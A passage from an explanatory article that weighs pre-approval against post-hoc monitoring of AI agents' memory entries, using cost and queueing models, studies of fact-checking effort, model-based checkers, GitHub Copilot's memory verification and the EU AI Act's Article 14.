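| $W$ | Days that a change waits for approval | 2 |

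Errors that the reviewers miss cost about the same either way, so the comparison depends on the ones they catch. A gate stops those before they do any harm. Under monitoring, each one is live for $T$ days and then needs repair. On the other hand, a gate delays every correct entry by $W$ days. Approval first is therefore cheaper when:

$$e\,d\,(HT + r) > (1-e)\,b\,W$$

If a wrong entry does $20 of harm a day, the left side is $0.05 \times 0.7 \times (20 \times 3 + 40)$, or $3.50 per change. The right side is $0.95 \times 2 \times 2$, or $3.80, so monitoring is slightly cheaper. At $100 a day the left side rises to $11.90, and approval is much cheaper. The two sides are equal at about $23 a day.

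In the refund case, $H$ depends on how many customers the false rule affects. Two affected requests a day at $50 each would make $H$ equal to $100. One a week would make it about $7 and the left side $2.15. Monitoring would then be cheaper, as long as someone actually looked within three days. If the shop waited for a complaint and the error lasted 72 days, the left side would be about $19. A team that monitors should use its actual delay for $T$, which may be much longer than the planned one.

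The model also represents harm as a steady daily average. That is reasonable for a stream of small refunds but not for an entry that could trigger one ruinous payment. For such an entry, a shop might sensibly require approval even if monitoring costs less on average.

### When the reviewers don't perform equally well

Equal detection rates are the least safe assumption. Let $d_A$ be the detection rate at an approval gate, $d_M$ the rate under monitoring, and $M$ the total cost of an error that the reviewers miss. Approval first is then cheaper when:

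$$e\,[(d_A - d_M)M + d_M(HT + r)] > (1-e)\,b\,W$$

Suppose missed errors stay live for 60 days and then cost $40 to repair. At $100 of harm a day, the total cost of a missed error, $M$, is $6,040. If the gate catches 70% of errors, monitoring is cheaper if it catches more than about 73%. At $20 a day, where monitoring had a slight advantage, approval is well ahead, $9.20 to $3.80, if monitoring catches only 60%. A difference of a few percentage points in the detection rate can therefore matter more than a few extra days of exposure.

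It isn't obvious whether people catch a larger share of errors by reviewing entries before or after they take effect. Someone who checks an entry three days later may have seen its effects, such as an odd refund. But monitoring doesn't force anyone to make a decision, so attention may lapse. A shop could find out by seeding the same kinds of error into both processes.

Wrongful rejections also add to the cost of a gate. Suppose its reviewers reject 10% of correct entries, and each stays out of the store for 30 days until the agent proposes it again. Suppose also that monitors delete no correct entries. The right side of the original comparison then rises from $3.80 to $9.12. Approval is still cheaper at $100 of harm a day, but at $20 it is now much more expensive. If monitors wrongly delete correct entries at the same rate, most of this difference disappears.

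Teams that monitor often check only a sample of changes. If they check one change in ten and catch 70% of the errors in those they check, they detect 7% of all errors. At $20 of harm a day, the left side of the second formula is then about $39. Sampling also saves the labour of nine checks in ten, but that saving would have to be worth more than $35 per change to make up the difference, so each check would have to cost about $40.

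### How a queue grows

The approval delay $W$ depends mostly on how close the reviewer is to full capacity. Suppose one reviewer works through a single queue in order, proposals arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the time per review also varies at random. (Formally, both the gaps between arrivals and the review times follow exponential distributions.) If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ proposals a day and $\lambda$ arrive, the mean time that a proposal spends waiting and under review is:

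$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With a capacity of 100 proposals a day and 90 arrivals, the mean wait is 0.1 day. Raising arrivals by 10%, to 99, makes the wait ten times as long, a full day, and increases the average number of unfinished proposals from 9 to 99. At 100 arrivals the formula gives no finite answer, because the reviewer can't use time lost when the queue was empty to catch up on a busy day.

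A little spare capacity shortens the delay just as sharply. If the reviewer facing 99 proposals a day could handle 110 instead of 100, the mean delay would fall from one day to about 0.09 day.

Agents can easily violate the assumption that proposed changes arrive at random. If a nightly consolidation job proposes 400 changes at once, a reviewer who handles 100 a day needs four days to finish them, and the average proposal waits about two days. Running the job less often would probably make the batches larger.

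If the same person has to check every live change, a backlog lengthens $T$ as well as $W$. When both equal the same delay, the result differs from the first example. At $20 of harm a day, approval is cheaper if the delay is under about 1.2 days, and monitoring is cheaper if it is longer. Above about $54 a day, approval is cheaper however long the delay, because each extra day costs more in harm from false entries than in lost benefit from correct ones. A long backlog is therefore a good reason to let changes go live before review only if errors in them would do little harm.

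### What it costs to check a fact

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed people checking facts in knowledge graphs, which store statements such as "this film came out in 2008". They divided the work into two steps. The checker has to establish what the statement is about, for instance whether "Michael Jordan" means the basketball player or the computer scientist, and then look for evidence that it is true. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the average times from that work as 45 seconds for identifying a subject and 25 seconds for verifying a fact. The time in seconds to check $F$ facts about $E$ different subjects is then roughly:

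$$\text{time} = 45E + 25F$$

Checking facts takes less time when several are about the same subject. Checking 50 facts about 50 subjects would take about 58 minutes, but 50 facts about 11 subjects would take 29 minutes. In a full test on a graph of more than two million facts about films and television, Gao and colleagues needed 3.53 hours to check 174 randomly chosen facts, or 73 seconds each. A sample grouped by subject took 1.4 hours to check and gave an estimate of the graph's accuracy with the same five-point margin of error.

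Proposals in an approval queue are best grouped by subject. A reviewer who has just reread the refund policy can judge five proposals about refunds faster than five on unrelated topics, and is more likely to notice if two of them conflict.

At $30 an hour, 73 seconds of checking costs about 60 cents. Checking the refund note would take longer than checking a film's release date, since the reviewer has to read a support conversation and compare it with the policy. But even a 15-minute check would cost $7.50, far less than the $40 at which sampling became cheaper in the example above. For entries that can do real harm, the obstacle is usually the number of checks rather than the price of each one.

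A team that only wants to know how accurate its store is needs far fewer checks. In Marchesin and Silvello's tests, estimating accuracy to within five percentage points took about 120 checks when 90% of the facts were correct and up to 380 when half were, regardless of the graph's size. At 70 seconds per check, that is about 2 to 7.5 hours of work.

The same researchers warn about stopping early. In one of their examples, a user checks 30 facts from a graph that is 90% accurate and happens to find no errors. The usual confidence interval then has zero width, as if the graph were certainly perfect. The Wilson interval, which they recommend instead, has a lower limit of about 89%. On a graph that was 99% accurate, 95% intervals calculated with the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time. The same problem would arise with agent memories that are mostly correct.

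Later audits can take less work than the first. Gao and colleagues reused their earlier checks and sampled only the newly added facts, which cut the work of re-evaluating a growing graph by up to 80%. However, they considered only additions, and an agent's old entries can go out of date. If a shop changed its refund window, an audit that reused last year's checks would still count the old window as correct.

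*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) examined 11,184 links that software had made between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. Experts checked 2,749 of the links and estimated that 91.5% were correct overall, with a margin of just under five points. Grouping identical terms reduced the estimated checking time by about 29% compared with checking the same number of links in random order. That saving matters only if a team wants to check that many links anyway, because by the standard formula a simple random sample of about 120 would give a similar margin for the overall figure. Grouping also lets an expert correct every occurrence of a wrongly linked term at once.

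### Sorting changes by risk

If a reviewer can't check everything carefully, the shop has to decide which changes most need careful review. This depends on four properties of an entry, each of which affects a variable in the cost model. The harm a false version could do and the number of people it would reach both raise $H$. Effects that are hard to reverse raise $r$. The source affects $e$, because a preference a user states outright is more likely to be recorded correctly than a rule the agent infers from one case.

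The shop might sort its entries like this:

| Entry | Why it differs | What happens to a write |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wants replies in bullet points | Trivial harm, one person affected, stated by that person | Live at once, and the manager can see and delete it |
| A parcel's delivery date | One customer affected, but the date may change | Live at once, and the agent checks the carrier's system before quoting it |
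| A repair tip inferred from several cases | Many customers affected, but a bad tip is usually reversible | Live for drafting replies, with a review within days |
| The refund window | Every customer affected, and the money may be gone for good | Waits for the manager responsible for refunds |

Unlike the refund rule, the formatting preference should not need approval before it takes effect. Suppose a wrong formatting preference does 10 cents of harm a day and costs $1 to fix, while a correct one is worth 20 cents a day. With the other values unchanged, a gate would prevent about 5 cents of expected harm per change and cost 38 cents in delay.

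Sorting also shortens the wait for changes that still need approval. If a reviewer can handle 100 changes a day and 99 arrive, the mean delay is one day. Sending only 20 of them to the reviewer cuts it to 0.0125 day. The reviewer could use the spare time to be more thorough. Over six working hours, a capacity of 100 reviews allows 3.6 minutes for each, while a capacity of 25 allows more than 14 minutes and still keeps the mean delay for the 20 changes to 0.2 day.

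The reviewer won't necessarily spend that time checking more carefully, since the people in Yan's experiment were no more careful when they received fewer prompts. The shop could make the longer check part of the task, for example by requiring the reviewer to open the source conversation and mark the sentence that supports the entry.

### Rules that sort automatically

With hundreds of writes a day, software will usually have to assign each entry to a tier. In Microsoft's proposed design, an agent can only nominate a fact for storage. A separate policy layer classifies the fact by its provenance, scope, sensitivity and purpose, and by who has authority to write it. The layer can reject the fact, quarantine it, or keep it for the current session only. In Microsoft's example of the project date that moved, a lead engineer's preferred layout for summaries becomes a lasting memory, but the date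 does not.

Other systems leave people out of the write decision. Munirathinam contrasts memorywire's approval step with *Governed Memory*, a design by Taheri that enforces its write policy automatically. Automatic enforcement makes sense for rules that software can apply exactly, such as "no agent may edit the refund policy". It is riskier for a rule such as "store only well-supported facts", because the software has to judge the support and may make the same mistake as the agent. Microsoft's article describes how to build such a layer but does not report how often it sorts entries wrongly.

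Suppose the shop's agent stores this instruction: "End every refund reply by reminding the customer of the 60-day window." It contains the same false rule that the manager was supposed to review, but a sorter that goes by type would let it through because it looks like a formatting preference. The shop could reduce this risk by sending any entry that mentions a price, a deadline or an entitlement to the strictest tier, whatever type the agent gives it.

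A sorter that relies on the agent's stated confidence can miss entries that need review. Munirathinam's memorywire gives each new entry a confidence field that defaults to 1.0, the maximum. A rule that sent only low-confidence entries to a person would therefore skip any entry for which the agent left the field blank. Even when the agent fills it in, the score may not help identify errors, because an agent that mistakes an exception for a rule may still report high confidence.

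As with alerts, a reviewer can estimate what the sorter misses by checking a random sample of the entries it lets through.

### A second model as checker

A language model can check far more entries than a person can, and two recent studies suggest that its judgments often match people's. In *AutoPKG* (2026), which builds knowledge graphs of products, a model and human annotators independently labelled 1,000 examples. They agreed on 86.7% of facts in the graph and on 84.1% of examples in a related task. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for both. Using the model's labels saved an estimated 2,560 hours of human work.

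In *GRID* (2026), which extracts facts from cybersecurity reports, three people reviewed 378 of a model's judgments. They agreed with 86.0% overall, but with only 80.6% of the 191 judgments about whether an extracted fact was correct. They rejected 12.4% of the facts the model had passed and accepted 27.9% of those it had failed. If a team had added every passed fact without review, about one in eight would have been wrong by the reviewers' standard. The proportion would be lower in a store with fewer errors to begin with.

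These agreement rates may also be too high. The reviewers in *GRID* recorded whether they agreed or disagreed with the model's judgment, so automation bias could have made them more likely to agree. The *AutoPKG* figures are more convincing because the annotators worked independently, though both parties could still be wrong when they agree.

How much an automatic checker helps depends on how its results are used. Suppose the checker flags 80% of false entries and a person catches 70% of the false entries they see. If the person reviews only the flagged entries, together they catch $0.8 \times 0.7$, or 56%, of false entries, which is less than the 70% the person would catch by reviewing everything. If the person reviews everything and either one can reject an entry, the rate rises to 94%, provided their misses are unrelated. However, people and automatic checks tend to miss some of the same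 errors, and this arrangement saves no labour.

Using a checker as a filter saves review time, but the person never sees the errors it fails to flag. This is worthwhile if the shorter queue lets the person catch a much larger share of the flagged errors. In this example, the person would have to catch 87.5% of them to match the 70% of all errors caught by reviewing everything alone.

Like any second reviewer, the checker also needs the source conversation and the shop's published policy, because the agent's summary may leave out the manager's exception.

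### Checking an entry when it is used

Checking an entry when it is written can't catch one that becomes false later. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, therefore checks stored entries again before using them. Each fact about a software project cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines in the current version of the code before applying the fact. GitHub's instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version if the lines contradict the fact, and to save the fact again with a new date if they support it.

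GitHub (2026) considered a separate service to remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and delete outdated entries. It decided against this because of the engineering work and model costs, and because the system would still have to reconcile entries with the code when an agent read them. In its tests, a few quick reads at the time of use added no significant delay.

To test the check, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case. This is encouraging, but GitHub doesn't report how many cases there were, and a citation to a nonexistent line is about the easiest kind of error to detect. The error in the refund note would be harder to detect, because the check depends on which source an entry has to cite. If the note cited the support case, an agent could open the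 case, find that the manager did approve a refund on day 60, and conclude that the note was sound. If it had to cite the published refund policy, the agent would see the error at once.

GitHub also compared its agents with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but GitHub didn't report results for memory without the check, so it's unclear how much the check contributed.

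Developers had to opt in to Copilot's memory in January 2026. By March it was on by default for individual subscribers to two paid plans, and project owners could review and delete their project's entries at any time, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). No one has to approve an entry first, so this is human-on-the-loop oversight. Copilot stores facts about a project only in response to actions by people who have permission to change its code.

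According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot handles personal preferences differently. No line of code can confirm a preference, so Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether it still applies. GitHub automatically deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. This removes a lot of clutter but offers little protection against the refund error, because an agent that keeps applying a false rule keeps it in use.

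In the cost model, a check at the time of use leaves fewer errors for people to catch. If it stopped 80% of wrong entries before they did any harm, the remaining error rate would be 1%. Even at $100 of harm a day, a gate would then prevent only $2.38 of expected cost per change while costing $3.80 in delay, so monitoring would be cheaper for an entry that previously needed approval. A shop with a reliable, machine-readable refund policy might therefore not need a person to approve every change to the agent's copy of it. It might not need the copy either, since the agent could read the policy directly.

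The check has to run at every use, whereas approval happens once. For an entry that agents read thousands of times a day, the shop could instead run the check whenever the source changes and before any payment.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the law limits the choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that deploys it, or do both.

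The people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention agent memory, and it doesn't require a person to approve each output. Either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight could satisfy it, depending on the risks. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

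A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, as screening job applicants is, or if it is AI in a product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including AI that serves as a safety component. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk. An agent that kept notes on job applicants and used them to rank candidates probably would be, and it would be hard to let people override or reverse its output without some way to correct the notes.

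These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

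Requiring awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The software company might clearly warn the shop about over-reliance, but the shop decides how many proposals the support lead has to review in a day.
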